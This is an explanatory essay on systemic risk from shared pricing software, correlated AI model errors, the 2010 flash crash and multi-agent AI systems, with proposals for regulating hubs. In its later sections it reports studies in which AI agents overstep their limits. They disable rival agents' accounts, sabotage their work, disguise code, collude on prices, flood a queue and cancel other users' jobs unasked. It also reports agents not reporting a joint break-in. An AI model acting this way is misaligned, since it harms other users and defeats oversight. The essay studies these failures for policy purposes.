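RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest supplier of software that recommends rents for American apartment buildings. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued it for helping competing landlords push up rents. No regulator ever designated RealPage as systemically important, but it now has duties much like those of a designated firm, which it accepted to settle the case.

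### How one program could raise many rents

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords who used two of RealPage's products gave it confidential data about applications, new leases, renewals and expected occupancy. It also alleges that RealPage trained its models on this data and used it to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors.

Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments and does not know how full the building across the street is. The landlord will probably lower the rent for fear of losing tenants to that building. But if the software has data showing that the neighbour is nearly full, it can recommend waiting for a tenant who will pay more. The neighbour gets the same help. The landlords never have to speak to each other, but renters lose the discount that came from each landlord's uncertainty.

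The government also objected that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on competitors' rents, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,900 and the ceiling is $2,100, and that without them the model would recommend $1,800 half the time and $2,200 the other half, for an average of $2,000. If the software enforces only the floor, the $1,800 recommendations become $1,900 and the average rises to $2,050. The higher rents then help set the floors for rival buildings.

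RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to Newsday. The company says its use of confidential data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). That is possible in a weak market, where software might cut rents sooner than a reluctant manager would. The two sides agreed to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial, so no court decided how much the software affected rents.

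### Why the supplier was the natural defendant

Only RealPage held every landlord's data and could rewrite the rules that turned it into rents. A landlord could cancel its own subscription, but could not see how its data affected other landlords' rents. The renters who brought their own lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Changing the behaviour of 50 landlords one at a time would be slow, while a change to the software reaches all of them at once, so RealPage was the least-cost avoider in Calabresi's terms.

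The government also alleged that the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and in January 2025 it added six of them to the case. Landlords could also defeat a remedy aimed only at RealPage by all moving to another supplier that pooled data in the same way.

The government's proposed settlement with Pinnacle, one of the six, deals with this. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle may not use any outside pricing product that draws on other landlords' confidential data, and must obtain a certificate from the product's vendor. It also may not agree with a competing manager to use a particular product. Its terms are stricter than RealPage's in one respect, because Pinnacle may not use an algorithm trained on other landlords' data, however old, while RealPage may still train its models on such data once it is old enough.

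### What the settlement requires

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement treats training a model separately from using it day to day.

| Subject | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Daily recommendations | Only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training data | At least 12 months old, and not from a lease still in force |
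| Geography | Current models may not use areas smaller than a state; future ones may not distinguish areas within the country |
| Price limits | As much room below the floor as above the ceiling, with the landlord choosing how much |
| Landlord's freedom | No obstacle to rejecting a recommendation, and no reward for accepting one |
| Supervision | A monitor for three years, whom RealPage pays; the government may inspect code and interview staff |

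In the example above, software that could recommend a rent 5% above the ceiling would also have to be able to recommend one 5% below the floor, or $1,805. The average recommendation would fall back to almost exactly $2,000.

The monitor's term can be extended by 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. Most of these terms resemble a bank supervisor's powers, including the right to examine how the models work. But the government obtained these powers only after suing RealPage, which had already had years to influence rents. RealPage pays the Justice Department no damages. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved separate settlements that give renters nearly $360 million, about four years after the first renters sued.

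The government told the court that the federal settlement with RealPage fully resolves its concerns (Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*), but critics quoted by Common Dreams say that fixing prices using public data is still price fixing. The settlement deals with the most suspicious features, but the critics have a point about what remains. If most landlords in a city use one model, they may respond to the same public news in the same way, even if they share no confidential information. The settlement does not limit how many of a city's apartments RealPage's software may price. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, mention the related danger that firms which independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may unintentionally keep prices high.

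### The trouble with everyone using the best model

Researchers call this dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. As with the shared screening tool described earlier, it leaves the average number of failures unchanged but concentrates them on the same days. If 100 firms use separate tools that each fail independently on 1% of days, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they share one tool with the same failure rate, all 100 fail together on 1% of days.

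In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can make everyone worse off, even if it is more accurate than any alternative the firms have, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts. This happens because the firms' mistakes then coincide.

Two firms can each have good reason to buy the same hiring tool and both end up worse off. For example, two firms want to hire the same outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides which chooses first. Each firm's own method independently recognises her half the time. If both use their own methods, at least one recognises her 75% of the time, so each firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring her. A vendor then offers a tool that recognises her 70% of the time, but ranks her last for every user when it fails. The first firm to buy it raises its own chance to 52.5% and lowers its rival's to 32.5%. The rival can improve its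 chance by buying the tool too, but each firm then has a 35% chance, which is lower than the 37.5% they started with.

The two firms together would hire her most often, 85% of the time, if just one of them used the tool. But neither wants to be the one without it, and the vendor has no reason to turn away a customer.

### People whom every system rejects

Monoculture can also harm the people these systems judge. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) recount how one employer after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm. He learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down for a mental health condition. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way in 2022 to measure how often systems that share components reject the same people.

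Hedden and Raghavan think that critics have exaggerated the danger. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though monoculture may change which ten. It is also not clear that monoculture makes the ten more likely to belong to one race or sex. A single algorithm might be biased against a group, but many different ones can also leave its members out, for instance if every employer ranks them second.

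This is a good reply about jobs but a weaker one about loans, because an employer that rejects one applicant usually hires another, while a lender can lend less. If three hundred lenders share a model that underestimates the same applicants, some people who would have repaid get no loan, and those loans may not go to anyone else.

Hedden and Raghavan accept the objection that several different algorithms, each as good as the single one, would together identify more good candidates. They suggest that one tool combining all the algorithms could do at least as well, but doubt that it is practical.

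### How alike are rival models?

Having several competing providers may not prevent shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

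Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Customers who all try to buy the best model may therefore get less diversity than they would expect from the number of brands.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers picked interviewees at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of them. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the target should not be a rate near zero.

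The researchers also ran a version in which each applicant could take only one job and each employer could fill only one. Applicants who found work were more likely to get an employer they wanted when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did.

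*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* disputes how much of this similarity is excessive. Two models may both fail a question just because it is very hard. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same sets of questions and accounted for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

But the researchers had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models shared. OpenAI's models seemed independent of one another when the researchers studied them alone, and similar only when they added other companies' models for comparison. The method may therefore hide a monoculture.

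The remedy depends heavily on why all the models were wrong, even though the reason makes no difference to the rejected applicant. If the models made the same mistake because they were trained on much the same text, a model trained differently might help. If the question is hard for any model, adding suppliers will not help much, and a person may have to decide.

More recent evidence also suggests that consulting several models is a weak safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so in about nine in ten of the majority's errors, a correct model was outvoted. A lawyer who checked every question on which the models disagreed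 could catch most of these errors, but that might mean checking a large share of all the questions.

Rewarding models for differing may not work either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites an experiment in which language models played games that rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. Human players adapted, but the models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

### When someone attacks the shared model

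Nagaraj and Lee consider deliberate attacks as well as accidental failures. A widely shared model is an attractive target for an attacker. Suppose it costs $5 million to find a way to manipulate a model, and the attacker can then steal $1 million from each firm that uses it. Attacking a model with one user would lose money, but attacking a model with 100 users would bring in $100 million at the same cost.

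They show that each firm in such a system spends too little on prevention because it ignores the harm its failure would spread to others. The further a firm's failure would spread, the larger the shortfall. They see this as the case for regulating cyber risk across the whole financial system instead of one institution at a time.

This argument supports duties on model providers, because a provider can close a security hole for all 100 firms at once. But Nagaraj and Lee put more weight on limiting dependence on any single model and on removing dangerous powers from agents. For example, an attacker cannot trick an agent into sending a large payment if the agent has no means of sending one.

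Their argument about attackers assumes that an attack costs the same however many firms use the model. That may not be true if a popular model's provider can afford much better security.

### What a duty on the provider can fix

A provider can repair a shared fault once for all its customers. If its contracts let it examine how customers use the model, it may also notice a pattern that no single customer would. For example, a lender might dismiss five odd rejections as chance, but a provider that saw 1,500 across three hundred lenders would have reason to suspect a fault.

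A related advantage of monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that an investigator knows where to look for discrimination when one algorithm determines all the outcomes. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how they interact and on which employer hires first. A market with a single hub may therefore be more fragile than a diverse one but easier to inspect.

The RealPage settlement had the advantage that the alleged harm passed through one company's data and code. Mistakes that rival providers share do not pass through a single company, so Anthropic could correct every fault it found in Claude without learning that a competitor's model rejects the same applicants. Even if every provider took perfect care, that would not make the market more diverse.

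In some markets, the company that runs the marketplace might do more to break up herding by AI models than any model provider could. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates a freight market in which AI models choose carriers. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but prices, capacity and ratings then responded to their choices. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules, not on the mix of models.

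### Concentration limits and surcharges

A more direct remedy is to limit how much of a critical activity may depend on one model. Hedden and Raghavan note that some critics would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. The table shows the earlier example of 100 firms with a 25% limit.

| Arrangement | Average failures a day | Chance that at least 25 firms fail on one day | Chance that all 100 fail |
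|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Four suppliers that fail independently | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four suppliers, with half of each one's failures common to all | 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If the suppliers are independent, the limit replaces a rare failure at every hospital with more frequent failures a quarter of the size. That is better for hospitals that can take one another's patients, because at least 75 of them will almost always be working. But if the four suppliers share half of their failures, all the hospitals will still fail at once half as often as with one supplier. The evidence on rival models suggests that this much overlap is a serious possibility for wrong answers, though less so for outages.

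A limit also forces some firms to use a worse model. Suppose the best model misjudges 2% of loan applications and the runner-up misjudges 3%. If a limit moves 100 lenders with 10,000 applications a year each to the runner-up, they will make 10,000 more mistakes a year. To justify the limit, a regulator would have to believe that the disasters it prevents would do more harm than those mistakes.

A surcharge is gentler, because firms that benefit most from the leading model can keep using it. Suppose the model is worth $50,000 a year more to each lender than its nearest rival. The regulator charges $2,000 per lender for each percentage point of the model's share above 25%, and the provider passes this on. Lenders will leave until the charge falls to $50,000, at a share of 50%. Like the BIS proposal for bank capital, the surcharge avoids a sharp threshold. But a rich provider could absorb the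 charge to keep its customers, leaving the market unchanged.

Either remedy requires the regulator to know which firms depend on which model, including those that use it through an integrator. A firm that changes models may also keep the same data, and two rival models given the same faulty price could make the same bad trade. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) warns of two oligopolies in finance, one in AI models and one in financial data, which includes Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. He suggests that authorities track which models firms use, how many rely on the same vendors, and whether different firms begin to act in the same way at the same time.

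Regulators could also directly measure how similar the models' errors are. Kim and colleagues point out that many models are already tested on the same benchmark questions, so comparing their wrong answers takes little work, yet few people do it. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but researchers have rarely examined what happens when several employers use the same algorithm. A regulator with power over designated providers could make them all assess the same few thousand loan applications, including some from people who repaid one lender after another had refused them. A limit on market share would protect many applicants if the models wrongly rejected mostly different people. If they rejected the same people, the lenders would do better to pay staff to review those cases.

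## Harm between separate automated agents: the 2010 flash crash and AI agents

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes while trading programs at many separate firms reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The crash left no time for the kind of next-morning review that a lender's staff can give a rejected loan application.

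Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly investigated the flash crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their full report to 30 September, so it took them nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading.

### How prices fell and recovered

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

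High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were among the first buyers. These firms avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. The official report found that in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The fund's program could not distinguish this churning from real demand. If other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the fast firms pass another 10,000 among themselves, the program sells 1,800 contracts in the next minute. If the fast firms' trading rises to 50,000, the program sells 5,400, even though demand from other investors has not increased.

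By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their earlier level.

Other traders had meanwhile spread the selling to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares or funds that follow the same index. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

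### Why supervising the largest trader would not have been enough

The fund company had made the largest change in its E-mini position of any trader that year. But it was solvent, its trade was an ordinary hedge, and its order came to about 1.3% of the day's volume. It was one of about 250 firms that traded the contract that hour. A supervisor testing for size or financial weakness would have had no reason to worry about it that afternoon.

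A supervisor could still have required the company to set a price limit on its program, which might have helped a great deal. According to the official report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. But the supervisor would have had to notice one setting in one program beforehand, and any other large seller could also have run its program without a limit.

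Supervising the fast firms would probably have revealed even less. Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini account to compare the firms' trading on 6 May with their trading on the three previous days. They found that the relationship between price changes and the firms' buying and selling did not change significantly as prices fell. An examiner who visited on 5 May would have seen the firms trading in much the same way, without doing obvious harm.

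During the 2010 flash crash, the fast firms and the slower dealers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Each firm would have looked prudent because it protected itself by keeping its position small, but this left nobody to absorb a large sale.

A much smaller trader may also have helped cause the 2010 crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders in the E-mini market. Prosecutors said he had been active on the day of the crash, though economists disagree about how much he contributed.

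### Whom the remedies bind

The five-second pause gave buyers time to return. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute them. It then sets a new price by auction. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC said it had worked with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* describes a refinement that took effect in 2013. Exchanges now block trades outside a band around a share's recent price. If a share has traded at about $40 for five minutes and the band is 5%, it can't trade below $38 or above $42. Trading can continue inside the band and returns to normal once buyers reappear, so a brief imbalance doesn't have to stop the market.

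The SEC also requires brokers to check customers' orders before they reach an exchange. In 2012 it ordered exchanges and brokers to build a shared audit trail, a record of every order in American shares and options.

| Remedy | Who must act | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Exchange | Lets orders accumulate before trading resumes | Linked markets may keep falling |
| Price band | Exchanges | Blocks trades far from recent prices | Covers shares, but not every linked market |
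| Order check | Broker | Blocks mistaken orders and those beyond a customer's limits | A large order from a rich customer can pass |
| Audit trail | Exchanges and brokers | Lets regulators reconstruct what happened | Helps mainly afterwards, and omits futures such as the E-mini |

These duties fall on the hubs that host or carry the trading, not on the largest traders. An exchange can stop a spiral without knowing who started it or whether anyone did wrong, but only in its own market. Kirilenko and colleagues point to another flash event in October 2014, in US government bonds, where the new bands for shares did not apply.

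### AI agents on the same team

AI agents can also do worse together than one would alone, even when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, on the same jobs. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

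The teams generally missed more patients than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or about 16 more missed cases among the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

The models ranked differently on a second job, building a program to recommend news articles. Teams again recommended more misinformation than single agents did, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A provider that tested its model on only one of these jobs would therefore have learned little about how it behaves on the other.

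Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were each responsible for only one part, so they were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news job.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models and forced a conflict that many real projects could avoid. But it gives integrators and deployers an easy precaution, and a reason to test the team of agents they use instead of relying on the provider's tests of a single agent.

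### AI agents that work for different people

Appointing a safety lead is harder when the agents belong to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for a shared resource. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models they used.

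| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent each | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight AI budget | Value of work done, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that put valuable work first |
| Queue for releasing software | Value released, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
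| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book a same-day visit |
| Group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate | Blocking checkout while messages were unread |

Larger teams had particular trouble with the shared budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. At the clinic, teams that could read shared patient notes but not exchange direct messages did at least as well as teams that could do both, with four of the five models.

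The group orders show most clearly what a host can do. In at least 94% of the completed orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had entered that agent's working context before it paid in only 47% to 67% of them. In the rest, the agent acted on outdated information about what the group wanted.

The researchers then reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, 46% succeeded when rerun unchanged, so chance explains part of any improvement. When only a lead agent could check out, 47% succeeded. When the ordering service blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 30%, 29% and 62%.

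This check is much like the exchange's pause. The host applies one simple rule to everybody, and nobody has to retrain a model. The scenarios were artificial. A single agent for everybody is rarely an option when the users are strangers or competitors, which makes the host more important, since it may be the only party they all deal with.

### Who could see the harm and stop it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on shared rules, or there is no central authority. The further a system moves from one organisation's control, the less that organisation can do by itself. A similar test for deciding the duties of hubs is to sort harms by who could see and stop them.

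| Who could see and stop it | Example | Would duties on hubs help? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | Its own agents break out of a test together | Yes, if the duties cover internal use |
| One host or integrator | Agents flood a shared queue | Yes, if the duties reach hosts and integrators |
| Several providers, but only together | A criminal divides a task between two companies' models | Partly, if the providers can share warnings |
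| Nobody | Society gradually comes to depend less on people | Very little |

#### One provider

The agents that interacted in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in were all OpenAI's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. Duties on developers suit such cases well if they cover internal use, as California's SB 53 does.

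A provider can also change how its model treats other agents. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a Claude model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. They mistook one another for saboteurs, disabled accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or did not end.

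That improvement suggests that testing and training can help, but Anthropic warns that more capable models don't reliably cooperate better. Its most capable models often locked the others out before ending the conflict. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of conflict between agents rather than assume that a more capable model will behave better.

#### One host or integrator

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents' provider might notice only heavy use by one customer, but the system's operator could limit each user to, say, one request a second.

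Sometimes the host only needs to share information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. When the agents learned that A had recently completed a job, sometimes all nine chose it, and three jobs failed while B stood idle. Each agent had used the evidence sensibly. If the services had published their queue lengths, later agents could have gone to B.

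None of the AI laws discussed so far designates a company because it hosts interactions between agents. The Digital Services Act may cover the largest marketplaces, but a freight exchange or a hospital ordering system could host thousands of agents and still be far too small to be covered. A rule based on activity would suit these hosts better than a list of designated companies. It could require any service that lets agents spend money or reserve scarce capacity to limit the agents' requests and be able to pause the agents.

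Hosts would still need supervision, because many earn a fee on every transaction and so make more money when agents trade faster. This gives them a reason to set their limits too high. Stock exchanges have the same incentive, which is why regulators do not leave price bands entirely to them.

#### Several providers, but only together

A criminal can combine models that are each safe on their own. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research by Erik Jones and others in which two models together completed harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone. For example, a fraudster might have one company's model translate an innocent-looking letter and use another model to choose the victims, so the first company would see only a translation. Gatekeeper liability would not help much if each provider could reasonably believe that its own part was harmless.

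Pricing agents raise a similar problem. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold products with identical wholesale costs. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. If rival shops used agents from different providers, each provider would see only part of the pattern. A marketplace could see all the prices but would find it hard to tell collusion from ordinary competition.

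A shortage that manufacturers' agents cause by copying one another's orders is also a harm between separate agents, unless the manufacturers all buy through one marketplace. No provider can test for such a shortage on its own, so the providers would need to test their agents together.

#### Nobody

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower danger. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any model malfunctioning or anyone planning it.

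If every employer in a country replaced 5% of its remaining staff with agents each year, each would employ about half as many people after 14 years. Each year's change might look like ordinary efficiency, but by the end the government would collect much less income tax from workers, and strikes would have much less force. Workers displaced by earlier technologies mostly found other jobs, so this outcome is far from certain. But required testing of Claude would not reveal this problem, because Claude would be doing what employers wanted.

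The largest providers could help measure such a change by publishing figures on the kinds of work their customers hand over. Voters and legislatures, not the providers, should decide through tax, employment and electoral law how much work people keep.

### Records and joint tests

An audit trail for agents would record which model each agent used, on whose behalf it acted and what it did. Hosts would have to verify these identities themselves rather than rely on the names agents give, because some agents in Anthropic's experiment with the three programming languages disguised their code as another agent's. An open-weight model may have no provider who can vouch for it, but the host can still require a known person or company to take responsibility for the agent.

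The records would help victims and regulators find the cause of a harm, but like the American audit trail, they would not stop a spiral that lasts a few minutes. Reid and colleagues list identity standards among the infrastructure still missing, so regulators could not rely on such records soon.

Joint stress tests could reveal some dangers earlier. Bank supervisors already test several banks against the same hypothetical recession. An AI regulator could put agents from several providers into a simulated market and spread a false rumour of a shortage. Suppose each agent orders 10% more stock when tested alone, but the average increase is 40% when the agents can see one another's orders. In the simple feedback model described earlier, this means each agent adds 75% of the average reaction around it to its own. The regulator could then test whether hiding recent orders, or delaying their release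 by an hour, lowered that figure.

Such tests would have to resemble the real market closely, because the teams of Claude agents behaved so differently on the two software jobs. They would also be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens. A hub could afford this more easily than a small integrator, so it would make sense for designated providers to pay for shared tests that smaller firms could use.

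### Shared warnings and a system-wide supervisor

Providers could warn one another about an attack or a dangerous interaction before it spread. But shared information can also cause harm, as it did when nine agents crowded onto one service. If customers were told that one provider's model was making mistakes, they might all move to the same rival and overload it. The RealPage case is a reason to keep prices and business plans out of the exchange. A neutral body could distribute details of the fault and stagger the advice to customers.

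Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more ambitious system. In banking, "macro-prudential" regulation deals with risks to the whole financial system rather than to individual banks. A government clearinghouse would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities, signs of autonomy and security failures, and pass them to groups of specialists who could respond.

The proposal would also measure computing power at risk, hours of adversarial testing and the robustness of a model's alignment. If a developer's capabilities grew faster, it would automatically have to strengthen its safeguards, much as a bank needs more capital when it takes on riskier assets. This is attractive because warnings often lead to nothing, as the American council's 2022 warning about interest rates did. But the measures are less reliable than a bank's accounts. A thousand hours of poor testing may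 reveal less than ten hours of good testing, and developers would have a reason to choose poor testing because it is cheaper.

The larger limitation is that the proposal in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* covers only systems that AI developers use internally, not the products they release. It could help with correlated dangers inside several laboratories, but it would not cover the manufacturers' purchasing agents or a fault in a group order. A supervisor for those would have to work with hosts and integrators, many of which don't develop models.

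The flash crash suggests that such a supervisor would need the power to coordinate pauses or slowdowns across markets. The E-mini steadied after its exchange paused trading, but some shares kept falling elsewhere. A body that could see several markets might have coordinated the pauses. For AI agents, the supervisor could ask linked marketplaces to slow orders at the same time, under limits they had agreed beforehand.

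Existing authorities could do some of this within their own sectors. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that the head of the Financial Stability Board wants regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models, partly because autonomous systems could spread disruption across borders. The Board can coordinate financial authorities, but it has no authority over agents that order medicines or book lorries. A single new supervisor could monitor every sector but would know much less about each market. Giving each sector's regulator the power to act, with a small central body to look for links between sectors, would probably work better.

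### Would hubs have to spy on their customers?

A provider that looked for harmful interactions could read a lot of private material. To notice that rival manufacturers' agents were copying one another, it might have to compare confidential orders from all of them. To check a group meal order, it might read that one person has to eat early because of a medicine. The provider could then misuse this information, lose it to a hacker or have to hand it to a government.

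But many of the remedies that worked need very little of this information. The Chicago exchange's safeguard reacted to orders and prices, not to the reasons behind them. The ordering service only had to check whether an agent had unread messages, without reading them. A limit on requests requires only a count of them. Duties on hosts can therefore be less intrusive than a duty on model providers to search all their customers' conversations for trouble.

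Records are harder to defend on privacy grounds, because investigators may need to know who ran an agent. The American audit trail drew the same objection, and in 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to it. An agent registry could leave identities with the host and give regulators only a code, which they could trace to a person after showing good reason.

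This would not catch a criminal who carefully divided a task between two providers, because each might see nothing suspicious. To find every such case, the providers would have to pool their customers' conversations. A narrower rule could let one provider ask another about a particular account once it had evidence of a crime, as American banks may do when they suspect money laundering. That rule would miss some criminals but preserve the privacy of millions of other customers.
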